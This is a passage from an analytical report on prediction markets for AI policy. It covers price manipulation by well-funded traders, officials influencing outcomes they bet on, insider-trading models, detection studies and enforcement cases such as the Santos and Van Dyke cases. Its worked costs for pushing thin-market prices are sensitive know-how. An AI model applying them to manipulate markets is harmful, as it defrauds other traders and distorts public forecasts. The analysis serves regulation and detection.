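
Traders in the older studies also had a better idea of the right price. Bettors at a racetrack know the horses' records, and people trading on a presidential election can compare polls and other exchanges. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, prices were much harder to shift when traders agreed with one another. The older experiments were also small. Rhode and Strumpf placed 15 bets in two related markets, too few to detect a modest effect that lasted for weeks.

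The Intrade trader succeeded for a different reason, which was to keep spending. Smart and colleagues studied this kind of manipulator in a simulated market with 100 ordinary traders and one "whale," a trader with far more money than anyone else. The whale always valued the contract at 60 cents when it was worth about 50. Smart and colleagues concluded that a whale needed about 40% of all the money in the market to cause a meaningful error. Their mathematical version gives a simple rule:

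price error = whale's share of the money × whale's error about the value

With 40% of the money and an error of 10 points, the price is off by four points.

That threshold assumes the whale is only 10 points wrong, but a manipulator can bid as if the event were certain. If an AI bill's true chance is 13%, that bid is 87 points too high, and by the same rule a four-point shift takes less than 5% of the money. When other traders have $19,000 between them, a manipulator with $1,000 has 5% of the total and moves the price by about 4.4 points.

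Copying makes this worse. Smart and colleagues found that mild herding toward the market price made little difference to how fast it recovered from a shock, while strong herding slowed the recovery and could make the price swing back and forth. While the whale is still trading, though, even moderate copying enlarges the error. If ordinary traders update by Rasooly and Rozzi's formula, the rule becomes

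price error = s × d / (1 − (1 − s) × λ)

where s is the whale's share of the money and d is its error about the value. For the manipulator with $1,000, the price error is 4.4 points if the others ignore the price (λ = 0), 8.3 points if they give it half the weight (λ = 0.5), and 18 points if they give it 80% (λ = 0.8).

### What a push costs after resale

A manipulator's net cost is what she pays for her contracts minus what she gets back by selling them or holding them until they settle.

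The $500 order in the thin market bought 3,350 Yes contracts at an average of 14.9 cents. If the trader sells them at once to the buyers already in the order book, she gets 11 cents for the first 800 and 10 cents for the rest, or $343. The push then costs her $157, compared with an average loss of $98 if she keeps the contracts. But if other people respond to the push by offering 15 cents for all of them, she gets back $502 and the push costs her nothing.

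The same holds with an automated market maker. With b = $1,000, pushing Yes from 13% to 30% costs $217 and gives her 1,054 contracts. What she gets back depends on how far other traders have reversed the push before she sells:

| Share of the push reversed | Price when she starts selling | She gets back | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | $217 | $0 |
| 25% | 26% | $184 | $34 |
| 44% | 23% | $159 | $59 |
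| All | 13% | $88 | $129 |

Manifold traders had reversed 25% of the price push after 7 days and 44% after 60 days, though a 17-point push would look odder than a five-point one and might not last as well. If the true chance is 13%, holding the contracts until settlement costs the manipulator $80 on average, so she should sell if most of the push has lasted and hold if it hasn't. Selling lowers the price again, to about 11% if traders have reversed 25% of the push, but the vote she wanted to influence may be over by then.

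Rhode and Strumpf similarly calculated that the trader behind the October 2004 attack would have lost a little over 10%, or roughly $2,000 on the $20,000, by immediately buying back the contracts at the prices that followed. At the same rate, a trader would lose about $45,000 on the $455,000 that Ibrahim and Zaki estimated for each quoted price jump in politics.

Making a bill look unlikely to pass ties up more cash but can cost even less. In the market with b = $1,000, an opponent would have to spend $956 on No contracts to push the price from 13% to 5%. If the true chance is still 13%, the opponent would lose only $48 on average, because the contracts pay out if the bill fails.

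## Traders who can influence the outcome

The opponent who manipulated the bill's price from 13% to 5% lost $48 on average because the bill's true chance of passing stayed at 13%. If she can also manipulate the outcome, cutting that chance to 5%, each of her 1,043 No contracts is worth 8 cents more on average, and the loss becomes a $36 profit.

### When a bet is worth acting on

Suppose a trader holds N contracts and can raise the chance that they pay by Δ, at a cost of c. Each contract pays $1, so acting on the bet is profitable if

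N × Δ > c

A committee aide who holds 15,000 Yes contracts on an AI bill and can raise its chance of passing by 10 points gains 15,000 × 0.10 = $1,500 on average. She has to weigh that against her time, the risk of losing her job or facing charges, and any harm she expects from the bill. For most people with a career in Congress, $1,500 wouldn't be enough. Someone who can sway the vote on how a disputed market resolves faces the same calculation.

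In a thin market the aide would struggle to buy 15,000 contracts at a good price. The order book described earlier had 4,000 Yes contracts on offer below 23 cents. If she can raise the bill's chance from 13% to 23%, she can buy those 4,000 for $630 and expect $920 back, a profit of $290. The next 500 contracts cost 30 cents each, more than the 23 cents she would expect back from each.

For a sole decision-maker, Δ can approach 1, which makes every contract offered below $1 worth buying. Someone who could enact the bill alone would buy all 4,500 contracts in that order book for $780 and collect $4,500, for a profit of $3,720, about 13 times the aide's.

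Blocking a bill is usually easier than passing one, but it pays little when the bill already looks likely to fail. If Yes costs 13 cents, a No contract costs 87 cents and can gain at most 13. If Yes costs 70 cents, a trader who buys No and then blocks the bill gains 70 cents for every 30 cents staked.

### Who controls an AI decision

Decisions about AI differ greatly in how many people share control. The table runs from the fewest to the most:

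| Decision | Who decides | What one person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | Sign it, delay it or drop it |
| Governor's veto | The governor, unless the legislature overrides it | Decide the fate of a bill that reaches the governor's desk |
| Agency rule | An agency head or a small commission, subject to White House review | Stop or delay the rule, or cast the deciding vote |
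| Act of Congress | 535 voting members and the president | Block it from a leadership post, but rarely secure its passage |
| EU law | 720 members of the European Parliament and the governments of 27 countries | Very little without allies |

The governor of Texas could impose or lift the state's data center moratorium without a vote of the legislature. But a single member of the European Parliament has almost no chance of changing the result of a vote, so even a large bet would give that member little reason to switch sides.

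A contract's terms can let far fewer people control the outcome than the table suggests. An aide with no influence over whether Congress passes a defense bill might have a lot of influence over one paragraph of it, and that paragraph could decide Polymarket's AI safety contract. Deadlines have a similar effect, because an official who can't stop a rule may still be able to delay it from December 30 to January 2, which is enough to make a contract with a year-end deadline settle No. If local measures count toward the data center contract, three members of a five-person town board can settle it.

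### When supporters and opponents both push

*Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models a company that runs a market on whether a project will finish on time. The traders are employees who can help or hinder the project. Each starts with an opinion, receives some private information, and then chooses how many contracts to hold and how much effort to put into changing the result. Effort raises or lowers the odds of success, and each additional unit of effort is more burdensome than the last.

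In the model, everyone who holds Yes helps the project and everyone who holds No hinders it. Much of this effort cancels out and is wasted, but the two sides' efforts are rarely equal.

Suppose two equally cautious traders bet on an AI bill, and one puts its chance of passing at 30% while the other puts it at 5%. In the model, the price settles at about 13%, which corresponds to the geometric average of their odds, and the traders hold the same number of contracts on opposite sides. Each tries to influence the outcome until a little more effort would no longer be worthwhile. The gain from that extra effort is proportional to the gap between the trader's own estimate and the price. This gap is 17 points for the optimist and 8 for the pessimist, so the optimist pushes harder and the bill becomes more likely to pass.

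The pessimist pushes harder than the optimist when the chance is above 50%. Manipulation by two such traders therefore moves the chance toward 50%, but Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that it never moves the chance past 50%.

The price in this model is a sound probability that the project will succeed, given everyone's interference. The company therefore can't use it to learn how likely success was before the market opened. Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that traders' appetite for risk doesn't depend on their wealth, and they expect the price to be biased if it does. They also assume that all traders know everyone can interfere, so the model doesn't cover a secret manipulator, which is the more worrying case for an AI bill.

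### Two voters who can also trade

In a small group, traders can do better by cooperating than by working against each other. Chakraborty and Das, in *Trading On A Rigged Game*, studied two people, Alice and Bob, who each have a private opinion and will vote Yes or No. The contract pays $1 if both vote Yes, 50 cents if they split and nothing if both vote No. Alice trades first. Bob may trade after her, and if he doesn't, he votes honestly.

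They trade with an automated market maker that starts at 50%. With Hanson's formula and b = $1,000, the game can go like this:

1. Alice buys Yes and raises the price. She now profits from a Yes vote, so anyone watching knows how she will vote.
2. If Bob trades, he knows Alice's vote and controls his own, so he knows exactly what the contract will pay.
3. He can vote Yes and buy until the price reaches 100%, or vote No and sell until it falls to 50%. If Alice left the price at 80%, he makes $223 either way. Below 80% he does better by agreeing with her, and above 80% by voting against her.
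4. Alice therefore stops at 80%. Bob votes Yes, she makes $470 and he makes $223.

Together they take $693, the most the market's sponsor can lose. Bob's own opinion has no effect on his vote. If Alice had thought Bob was more likely to favor No, she would have sold until the price reached 20%, and both would have voted No.

This collusive equilibrium depends on Bob being reasonably likely to trade. If he will probably stay out and vote honestly, Alice can't count on his cooperation. She does better by forecasting his vote and setting the price at the average vote she expects. Chakraborty and Das work through two examples with this kind of market maker, and Alice switches to forecasting only if the chance that Bob stays out exceeds 83% in one and 96% in the other.

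| | If Bob is likely to trade | If Bob will probably stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Price after Alice trades | 20% or 80% | The average vote she expects |
| Final price if Bob trades | The actual result | The actual result |
| Final price if he doesn't | 20% or 80% | The average vote Alice expects |

When Bob trades, the final price is perfectly accurate, but only because both voters arranged for it to be. Someone who checked the market's record would find nothing wrong.

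The game resembles a vote on a small commission or town board more than a vote in Congress, where hundreds of members have no bet. Chakraborty and Das sketch a version with extra voters who don't trade and find that it still has two kinds of equilibrium. They also assume that voters face no penalty for switching a vote, which is a much bigger departure from real politics.

### When the rule matters more than the bet

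*Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) models two traders who work on a project together. Working hard brings each of them a reward or a cost outside the market. If working hard and slacking off have the same value to them, the market can distort both their work and their forecasts. If the difference in value falls within a certain range, both traders work as they would have without the market and report their beliefs honestly.

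AI companies are an extreme case of this, because a rule can matter far more to them than any bet. Suppose a bill would cost a developer $5 million, and the developer holds N Yes contracts. Raising the bill's chance by Δ then changes its expected wealth by

(N − 5,000,000) × Δ

The developer would need more than five million contracts before it wanted the bill to pass, but the order book above had only 4,500 for sale. Campaign groups also have little reason to change sides for a few thousand dollars, since their members and donors care about the law and would be furious to find out.

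Either kind of organization might still place a bet. The developer could buy Yes contracts as insurance against the bill, but all 4,500 would cover less than 0.1% of its loss. Publicity is a more plausible motive, since moving the price in a thin market costs little. An organization could bet for either reason without changing its position on the bill.

The incentive condition matters most for people who have some control over a decision but little stake in it. A legislative aide, a government contractor or a clerk who schedules publication may not care whether an AI rule appears this month or next. For these people, c is mostly the risk of getting caught, which is why bans on officials' trading matter.

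### Payment rules that don't reward harm

Paying people for forecasts can give them a reason to change the outcome. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) worry that a market on terrorist attacks could encourage terrorism and that a company's market on a product release could encourage sabotage. They work out which payment rules reward honest forecasts without ever making the harmful act profitable.

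A simple rule of this kind would work for forecasts of a major AI accident. Suppose a forecaster reports a probability r, and the sponsor pays

$100 × (1 − (outcome − r)²)

where the outcome is 1 if the accident happens and 0 if it doesn't. Reporting her true belief gives her the highest average payment. But if she reports 80%, she receives $96 after an accident and only $36 otherwise, so causing the accident would earn her $60. Now add a $100 bonus whenever no accident happens. She receives $136 without an accident and $96 with one. Her best forecast is still her true belief, because the bonus doesn't depend on what she reported, and no forecast makes an accident profitable.

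*Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) applies the same idea to employees who predict when they will finish a task. If the company pays only for accuracy, employees can predict a late date and then work slowly enough to hit it. Bacon and colleagues add a penalty for time, large enough that finishing sooner always pays more.

However, Shi and colleagues prove that in the worst case, the cost of such a rule relative to an ordinary one grows in proportion to the number of forecasters. An automated market maker pays each trader only for improving on the previous price, so its total loss is limited, but the accident bonus has to go to everyone who might otherwise cause the accident. With 1,000 forecasters, the bonuses alone could cost $100,000.

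The sponsor must also know which outcome is harmful. That is easy to judge for an accident, but people disagree about whether the harmful outcome is an AI bill passing or failing. A government agency could use these rules to collect forecasts of AI accidents from its own staff. Kalshi and Polymarket couldn't easily use them for legislation, since their traders mostly win money from one another and no sponsor pays the bonuses.

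### Bets on one's own actions

The clearest real case is George Santos, a former congressman who bet on Kalshi that he would not attend President Trump's 2026 State of the Union address. NPR's *Kalshi bans former congressman George Santos for life* reports that he posted a video days before the speech promising to be there. He then told his followers that he was watching it in an airport. He had complete control over the outcome and gave up little by staying away.

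George Santos had to give up $17,570 in profit, pay a $17,500 penalty and stop trading for three years, according to Gaming Intelligence's *CFTC issues fine and trading ban to former congressman George Santos*. Kalshi fined him another $71,356 and banned him for life. Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union* (2026) describes the settlement as the agency's first enforcement action alleging manipulation in a prediction market. The CFTC objected to his misleading statements, which were meant to move the price in his favor. He may never have planned to attend the State of the Union, so it isn't certain that the bet changed what he did.

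The fines give a rough idea of how likely detection must be to deter a trader. A trader who expected to keep $17,570 if undetected, and to lose that profit and pay both fines if caught, would lose money on average only if the chance of getting caught was above about one in six.

Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, decided several contracts, apparently without any interest in the money. People had bet about $84,000 on which words speakers would use during the company's earnings call in October 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) recounts that Armstrong ended the call by reciting "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3." Legal Sports Report's *Predictions Integrity Questioned As Coinbase CEO Reads Markets* quotes his later comment, "lol this was fun," and his explanation that the idea was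 spontaneous. Because he apparently had no bet of his own, this wasn't outcome manipulation as defined here, but traders on the losing side lost as much as they would have if he had bet.

Political candidates have less control over their contracts because they can guarantee a loss by dropping out but can't guarantee a win. Kalshi said it punishes even tiny bets because candidates "can influence a market based on whether they stay in or out," according to Raw Story's *3 congressional candidates fined and banned after getting caught betting on elections*.

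The three candidates in that case had each bet about $100 or less. One of them, Minnesota state senator Matt Klein, had bet $50 that he would win a congressional primary. He was also cosponsoring a state bill to ban most prediction market betting. Another, Mark Moran, told Bedayn and Riddle (2026), in *Kalshi fines and suspends 3 congressional candidates for betting*, that he had bet to draw attention to the influence of these exchanges on elections. Kalshi fined him more than $6,200.

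In August 2026 Kalshi suspended Stephen Cloobeck, a billionaire who had bet $10,000 on his own since-abandoned campaign for governor of California. NPR's *Campaign staffers keep trying to bet on races* reports that, according to Kalshi, "dozens" of campaign staffers have tried to bet on their own candidates since May. Kalshi blocked those trades by comparing its users with the staff named in federal campaign records. A bet on one's own candidate mostly strengthens an existing wish to win, so these cases are better evidence that insiders are willing to bet than that bets change elections.

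### Ten seconds of Bitcoin trading

The best measurements come from contracts on the price of Bitcoin. On February 12, 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin ends a five-minute window at or above its starting price. A trader who holds the contract can buy or sell Bitcoin itself just before the window closes. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, looked for such trades on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, by comparing trading before and after the launch.

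After the launch, net buying or selling in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50%. The rise was 3.9 times as large in windows where the contract was priced near even, when a small push could decide the result. Prices then partly reversed, which should not have happened if real news had moved them. In the near-even windows, about a quarter of the move reversed within ten seconds.

Dai and colleagues then examined the tenth of windows with the most unusual last-second trading. When that trading pushed against the favorite in a near-even contract, the underdog won 65% of the time, compared with 41% in normal windows. If the push caused that whole difference, Δ was 24 points, and a trader with 15,000 contracts would gain $3,600 before the cost of the push. Sides that the market gave at least a 90% chance lost 34% of the time when the push went against them and 1% of the time in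 normal windows.

Those upsets don't prove intent, because a large burst of trading moves the price whatever its motive. Hedging is the obvious innocent explanation, but it seems less likely because a hedger would normally build the position gradually and would have almost nothing left to hedge once the result looked nearly certain.

Dai and colleagues identified 821 of roughly 243,000 accounts as likely manipulators. Over about two months, these accounts made $8.2 million in the suspicious windows and broke even in the rest, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the suspicious windows. Because the researchers selected the accounts by their profits, some of the owners may just have been lucky.

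The strongest evidence comes from a rule change in August 2026, when Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, soon taken over the final 60 seconds. A ten-second push now moves the settlement price only a sixth as much, and the last-second surge has largely disappeared. By the same method, 921 accounts made $7.4 million in suspicious windows in the 79 days before the change and $8,000 in the 79 days after. Longer contracts also help. Under the original settlement rule, Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract produced only about 7% more last-second trading and had no detectable effect on Bitcoin's price.

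Dai and colleagues call this settlement manipulation because the push changes the price used to settle the contract, not Bitcoin's underlying value. The remedy may also work for some AI contracts. For example, a contract on a moratorium could pay only if the measure stayed in force for six months, which would rule out the one in Texas. This condition would be less effective against a clause added to a defense bill, since Congress rarely repeals a law within months of passing it.

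No regulator or exchange appears to have publicly accused anyone of changing an AI policy decision to win a bet. In October 2026 Kalshi was examining a handful of small bets that had correctly picked the next White House press secretary, according to Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (2026). The question in that case is who knew about the choice early, not whether a bettor influenced it.

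The small sums in AI policy contracts may be enough to explain the lack of cases. Manipulation would also be much harder to detect than it was with Bitcoin, where Dai and colleagues could compare thousands of nearly identical windows. A committee chair drops an AI bill only once and can usually give a respectable reason for it.

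## Insider trading and what it does to prices

A committee aide who learns in confidence that the chair will drop an AI bill can profit without influencing anyone. If she buys No while Yes still costs 20 cents, she pushes the Yes price down toward the bill's true chance, making the price a better forecast.

Insider trading also costs other people money, because whoever took the other side of the trade paid 20 cents for a Yes contract that was almost worthless. Traders who expect to trade against many insiders will demand better prices or stop trading, and the price then no longer reflects what those traders knew about the bill.

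### How insiders widen the spread

The economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom published the standard model of this problem in 1985. Suppose a market maker puts a bill's chance of passing at 20%. Of every 1,000 traders who come to her, 100 are insiders who know whether the bill will pass. The other 900 have no inside information and are equally likely to buy or sell Yes. She can't tell them apart, and competition from other market makers means she can only break even.

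If the bill is going to pass, 550 of the 1,000 will buy Yes, namely all the insiders and half of the others. If it is going to fail, only 450 will. A purchase is therefore a sign that the bill will pass, and to break even she must charge

0.20 × 550 / (0.20 × 550 + 0.80 × 450) = 110 / 470 = 23.4¢

By the same reasoning, she can pay only 90 / 530 = 17.0 cents to someone who sells Yes. The gap between the two prices covers her losses to insiders. In general, if the bill's chance is π and insiders make up a share α of traders, she

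- sells Yes at π(1 + α) / (π(1 + α) + (1 − π)(1 − α))
- buys Yes at π(1 − α) / (π(1 − α) + (1 − π)(1 + α))

| Share of insiders | Buys Yes at | Sells Yes at | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20¢ | 20¢ | 0¢ |
| 10% | 17¢ | 23¢ | 6¢ |
| 18% | 15¢ | 27¢ | 12¢ |
| 50% | 8¢ | 43¢ | 35¢ |

The spread can keep widening as it drives out uninformed traders. If half of the 900 uninformed traders decide that 6 cents is too much and leave, the insiders' share rises from 10% to 18% and the spread nearly doubles, which may drive out more uninformed traders.

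More insiders do make each trade more revealing. After a trade, the market maker takes the price she just charged or paid as her new estimate of the probability that the bill will pass. Three purchases in a row raise her estimate from 20% to 43%, 69% and then 87% when half of the traders are insiders, but only to 31% when 10% are. If the bill is in fact going to pass, her estimate takes an average of six trades to reach 87% with half insiders and about 170 with 10%.

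A market price can reflect what people outside Congress know only if they are willing to trade. An analyst might count likely votes and put a bill's chance of passing at 35%. If the market maker sells Yes at 23 cents, the analyst buys, and her research moves the price. If the market maker buys at 8 cents and sells at 43, she has no reason to trade, so the price never reflects her research.

### Who pays for insiders on Kalshi

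Market makers on Kalshi haven't left, even where insiders seem common. Bartlett and his coauthor Maureen O'Hara compared "single-name" markets, which concern one company or person, with markets on inflation, stock indexes or cryptocurrency prices. A few people can know the outcome of a single-name market in advance, which is rarely possible in the other group. Trades moved prices more in the single-name markets, and the moves lasted, as one would expect if some traders were informed. Yet spreads in those markets were only modestly wider.

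The model implies that spreads should have been much wider. Market makers mostly hold their contracts until settlement, so one who sells Yes at 50 cents to an insider loses the full 50 cents. If a fifth of her buyers were insiders, she would have to charge 10 cents above the fair price to break even, but the typical markup was about 3 cents.

Market makers nevertheless earned 1.9 cents per contract in single-name markets, compared with 0.8 cents in the others, because traders bet too heavily on Yes, as described earlier. Traders who accepted standing offers chose Yes in 60% of single-name trades, but only 31% of those markets settled Yes.

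Insider trading moved the price in the right direction on a contract about whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl. His stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, and fraternity members bet on No. The Yes price fell from about 70 cents to 30, and Bezos didn't attend. Market makers lost money on those early trades but finished $29,274 ahead because other people kept buying Yes.

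In contracts on AI policy, bettors' mistakes may cover less of the losses to insiders. Bartlett and O'Hara found that Yes contracts were overpriced by 4.5 percentage points in single-name markets but by only about 1.1 points in politics. A market on an executive order resembles a single-name market, because one person decides and a small staff knows early. But if the people betting on it behave like other political traders, they would overprice Yes by much less than traders in single-name markets do. Contracts on AI policy also attract very little trading, so there would be fewer mistakes to profit from.

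Market makers can protect themselves by watching for one-sided trading. In single-name markets priced between 30 and 70 cents, they usually made about $40 on each $500 of trading, but they lost $12 when recent trading was most one-sided. A market maker who notices this pattern may withdraw her offers, leaving a thinner order book.

But one-sided trading doesn't prove that insiders are trading. Weather traders often trade in the same direction because they read the same forecasts, even though nobody can know tomorrow's temperature. Weather markets settled Yes 40% of the time after heavy buying of Yes, and 66% of the time after heavy buying of No.

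### Testing a 70% win rate

Polymarket's public record of trades lets researchers search for insiders by their behavior. Mitts and Ofir, in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, screened more than 93,000 of its markets from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each "wallet-market pair," meaning one account's trading in one market, on five signals:

- the size of the bet compared with other people's bets
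- its size compared with the trader's other bets
- its profit
- how soon before the event the trader placed it
- how consistently the trader bet in one direction

The screen flagged 210,718 pairs, which won 69.9% of the time. Mitts and Ofir report that this win rate is more than 60 standard deviations above chance and estimate the total anomalous profit at $143 million. They consider the profit estimate almost certainly too low because the screen ignores sales and positions below $500.

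Profit helps determine what the screen flags and is also its main result, so some of the 70% would appear even if nobody had inside information. Suppose 2,000 people who know nothing each buy Yes at 50 cents in separate markets, and 1,000 of them win. If the screen flags 7% of the winners and 3% of the losers, it flags 70 winners and 30 losers. The flagged group then has a 70% win rate by luck alone, even though winning made a person only about 2.3 times as likely to be flagged.

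The effect depends on the prices people paid. At 30 cents, a winning purchase would have to be 5.4 times as likely to be flagged as a losing one to produce the same win rate. At 70 cents, even uninformed buyers win 70% of the time. The timing signal could flag such purchases more often, since many contracts have a clear favorite by the end.

The profit figure has the same weakness. The $143 million comes to about $680 per flagged pair. If the lucky and unlucky buyers in the 50-cent example had each staked $1,700, the flagged group would also have averaged a $680 profit.

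Mitts and Ofir used a permutation test, which compares the real data with many randomly shuffled versions, to estimate what chance alone would produce. This addresses the objection only if every shuffled version goes through the same screen, including the profit signal. A cleaner check would flag trades using only the other four signals, then compare their win rate with the prices paid. There could still be a lot of informed trading, but neither the win rate nor the profit total measures it reliably.

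Even a real information advantage isn't necessarily improper. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts calls the analysis "just a statistical screen." He would also count a trader's own county-by-county election model as nonpublic information. Under the definitions used here, betting on such a model is informed trading but not insider trading.

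### Skilled accounts and one-time bettors

Gomez-Cram argues in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that a well-informed minority of traders makes prices accurate. His team studied 1.7 million Polymarket accounts from 2023 to 2025 and found that about 3% produced most of the price discovery, the process by which prices come to reflect information. The majority supplied most of the volume without improving accuracy, and their losses paid for the minority's profits.

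Nechepurenko (2026), in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, explains how the team found these accounts. They randomly switched the direction of each account's actual bets, event by event, 10,000 times. An account counted as skilled if its actual profit beat at least 95% of the random versions.

By that standard, 3.14% of accounts were skilled. That share alone is weak evidence of skill, because up to 5% could pass by luck. Repeating the test gave better evidence, since 44% of the accounts that passed on one set of events passed again on another, compared with about 10% of mutual fund managers in similar studies.

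This kind of skill doesn't require secret information, and Nechepurenko points out that the test can't distinguish someone with classified information from a sports bettor who reads injury news quickly. The test also misses the classic insider, who opens an account, bets on one event and disappears. For example, it labeled three suspicious accounts that bet on the capture of Venezuela's president as merely lucky.

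Gomez-Cram's team therefore used a separate rule for suspected insiders. It flagged accounts that opened in the seven days before an event, traded only on that event, made at least $1,000 and never traded again. These 1,950 accounts made an average profit of about $15,000, or roughly $29 million in all. That is a fifth of Mitts and Ofir's total, though the two studies cover different periods.

Net buying by the 1,950 accounts predicted how contracts would settle, partly because the rule used to select them includes only accounts that made money. The rule can flag a newcomer who bet on a whim during election week and won, but not one who lost. Nechepurenko notes that nobody has reported how many of the flagged accounts belonged to insiders.

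The team also found that trading by these accounts did not significantly reduce pricing errors. If most of the accounts belonged to insiders, those insiders took money from other traders without making prices measurably more accurate.

### Prices that move before the news

Another way to look for insiders is to ignore the traders and examine the price. Nechepurenko (2026), in *ForesightFlow*, proposes an information leakage score:

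leakage = (price just before the news − opening price) / (final value − opening price)

If a contract opens at 20 cents, reaches 60 cents just before the news and then pays $1, the score is 40 / 80 = 50%, meaning half of the eventual move came before the news. A high score doesn't prove insider trading, since good public forecasting would produce one too.

The score proved hard to use. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, tried it on 12,708 Polymarket contracts about military action, company announcements and regulatory decisions. Only 88 produced a score, and only 12 of those scores stayed reasonably stable when the assumed time of the news shifted by a few hours or a day.

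Government decisions are especially hard to date. An agency may vote on a rule one week, announce it the next and publish it later. Two AI systems separately dated a sample of 14 formal decisions, such as agency rules and Senate confirmations, and chose the same day for only 5 of them.

The typical score was negative in every group of contracts, so prices usually moved away from the eventual outcome before the news. Deadlines may explain much of this. Suppose a contract opens at 50%, and the event has the same chance of happening each day until it happens or the deadline passes. If half the time passes without the event, the price should fall to about 29%. If the event then happens, the score is (29.3 − 50) / (100 − 50), or about −41%, even though nobody leaked anything or traded foolishly.

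Nechepurenko tried to subtract this effect. For formal decisions since late 2024, the correction moved the typical score from −21% to −2%, but for scheduled announcements the score stayed close to −80%. However, in the published formula, the expected price rises from zero when the contract opens to the opening price at the deadline. It should start at the opening price and fall. If the calculations used that formula, the corrected scores are unreliable.

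The scores show no typical early move toward the outcome, but this doesn't contradict Mitts and Ofir, because a few insiders could trade profitably in contracts whose prices hardly move. Nechepurenko's list of publicly suspected insider cases covers 32 markets. Only one of them, on the US securities regulator's approval of Bitcoin funds, produced a score, which was about 1%.

### A raid, an airstrike and a press secretary

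The best-documented case involves the January 3, 2026 raid in which US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela. Prosecutors say that Gannon Van Dyke, a special forces soldier, helped plan the raid and bet on it through Polymarket. According to ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026), he allegedly spent $33,934 on Yes contracts in 13 trades between December 27 and January 2, and made $409,881.

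Prosecutors charged Van Dyke in April, and he pleaded not guilty. His lawyers argued that the contracts weren't swaps, the kind of derivative that federal commodities law covers, but failed to get the case dismissed. Tupikova (2026) reports in *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* that whether the contracts were swaps remains a question for the trial. Jury selection began on December 7, and opening statements were expected the next day, according to Fisher (2026) in *Opening statements in trial of soldier who allegedly bet*.

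Prosecutors also say Van Dyke signed agreements not to disclose details of his missions. His lawyers plan to argue that this kind of trading by military personnel was not widely regarded as illegal or improper.

If the charges are right, Van Dyke's profit shows how inaccurate the price still was. He paid less than 8 cents for every dollar he got back. He could have made almost no profit if insiders had already pushed the contracts close to their final value.

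The price was also far from the outcome before the US and Israeli strike on Iran on February 28, 2026. Mitts and Ofir describe six new accounts that together made about $1.2 million by buying Yes in the hours before the attack, at prices as low as 10 cents. One account made about $553,000 after placing its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance of a strike. The timing is suspicious, but no one has publicly shown what these traders knew.

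The October 2026 bets on the next White House press secretary, which Kalshi was examining, are weaker evidence. They were small, and when enough people bet on long shots, a few will be right by luck.

### What AI insiders know

OpenAI fired an employee over trading on prediction markets, and Mitts and Ofir mention a trader who appeared to know in advance about the launch of OpenAI's web browser. Federal prosecutors have charged a Google engineer with using company information to trade on Polymarket, according to Columbia Law School. These cases concern company secrets, but employees who would bet on a product launch might also bet on a regulation their employer hears about early.

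None of the cases that Mitts and Ofir describe involves a contract on AI policy. That is weak evidence that such trading hasn't happened, because the existing methods would miss most of it:

- Mitts and Ofir's screen ignores positions below $500. The average transaction in Polymarket's AI safety contract was $57.
- Their data end in February 2026, before that contract's price fell from 30 to 9 cents.
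- Nechepurenko's leakage study excludes contracts with less than $50,000 in volume and deadline contracts that settled No, such as Polymarket's AI safety contract for 2025.
- Kalshi doesn't publish which account made each trade, so outside researchers can't search for suspicious accounts there.

Who could trade early depends on the decision. With an executive order on AI, for example, the staff who draft it know its contents first. Lawyers and officials at the affected agencies may see it next, followed by companies that the White House consults or invites to the signing. Any of them could know an order is ready before the public knows whether there will be one.

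In Congress, insiders usually know something narrower. Aides may learn that a chair will drop a bill, or that negotiators have put an AI clause into the final text of a defense bill. Knowing about such a clause may be the biggest advantage in trading Polymarket's AI safety contract, because other traders are watching the bills with AI in their titles. Party leaders' vote counts are valuable too, but members can still change sides.

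Some insiders know only the timing. For example, an official who knows that a rule will come out in January instead of December can safely buy No on a year-end contract. Nechepurenko found that most documented cases involve contracts with a deadline.

### Accurate too late

An insider has good reasons to wait before trading. A president can abandon an order that looked certain a month earlier, so early knowledge is less reliable. A late bet also ties up money for less time and gives the exchange less time to ask questions. The main reason to hurry is that another insider may buy first.

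In the known cases, the trades came too late to give anyone else much warning. The alleged Maduro trades began a week before the raid, and the Iran trades came within hours of the strike. Those cases may not be typical, because researchers look for late trades. Mitts and Ofir's screen treats trading close to the event as suspicious, and the rule that found 1,950 accounts only includes accounts that are at most a week old. Both would probably miss an official who bought a few contracts each week for three months.

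Late trading matters for anyone who uses the price to plan. Suppose an AI developer needs three months to hire staff for mandatory safety testing. If the price stays at 15% until the night before the president signs the order, then jumps to 80%, the developer gets no useful warning, even though the market would look well informed if judged by its final price.

Fear of insiders can also make the price less informative during those three months. If market makers expect half the traders in the contract to be insiders, they may bid 8 cents and ask 43 from the first day. The analyst who puts the chance at 35% then stays out, so the price the developer sees never reflects the analyst's estimate.

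## Rules on insiders, manipulation and which contracts may be listed

If the law kept insiders out of a contract on an AI executive order, market makers could narrow the spread and the analyst could afford to trade. US law already forbids some insider trading and manipulation and limits which contracts an exchange may list. But a person can know a great deal about an AI policy decision, or have some power over it, and still trade legally.

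### What the law already forbids

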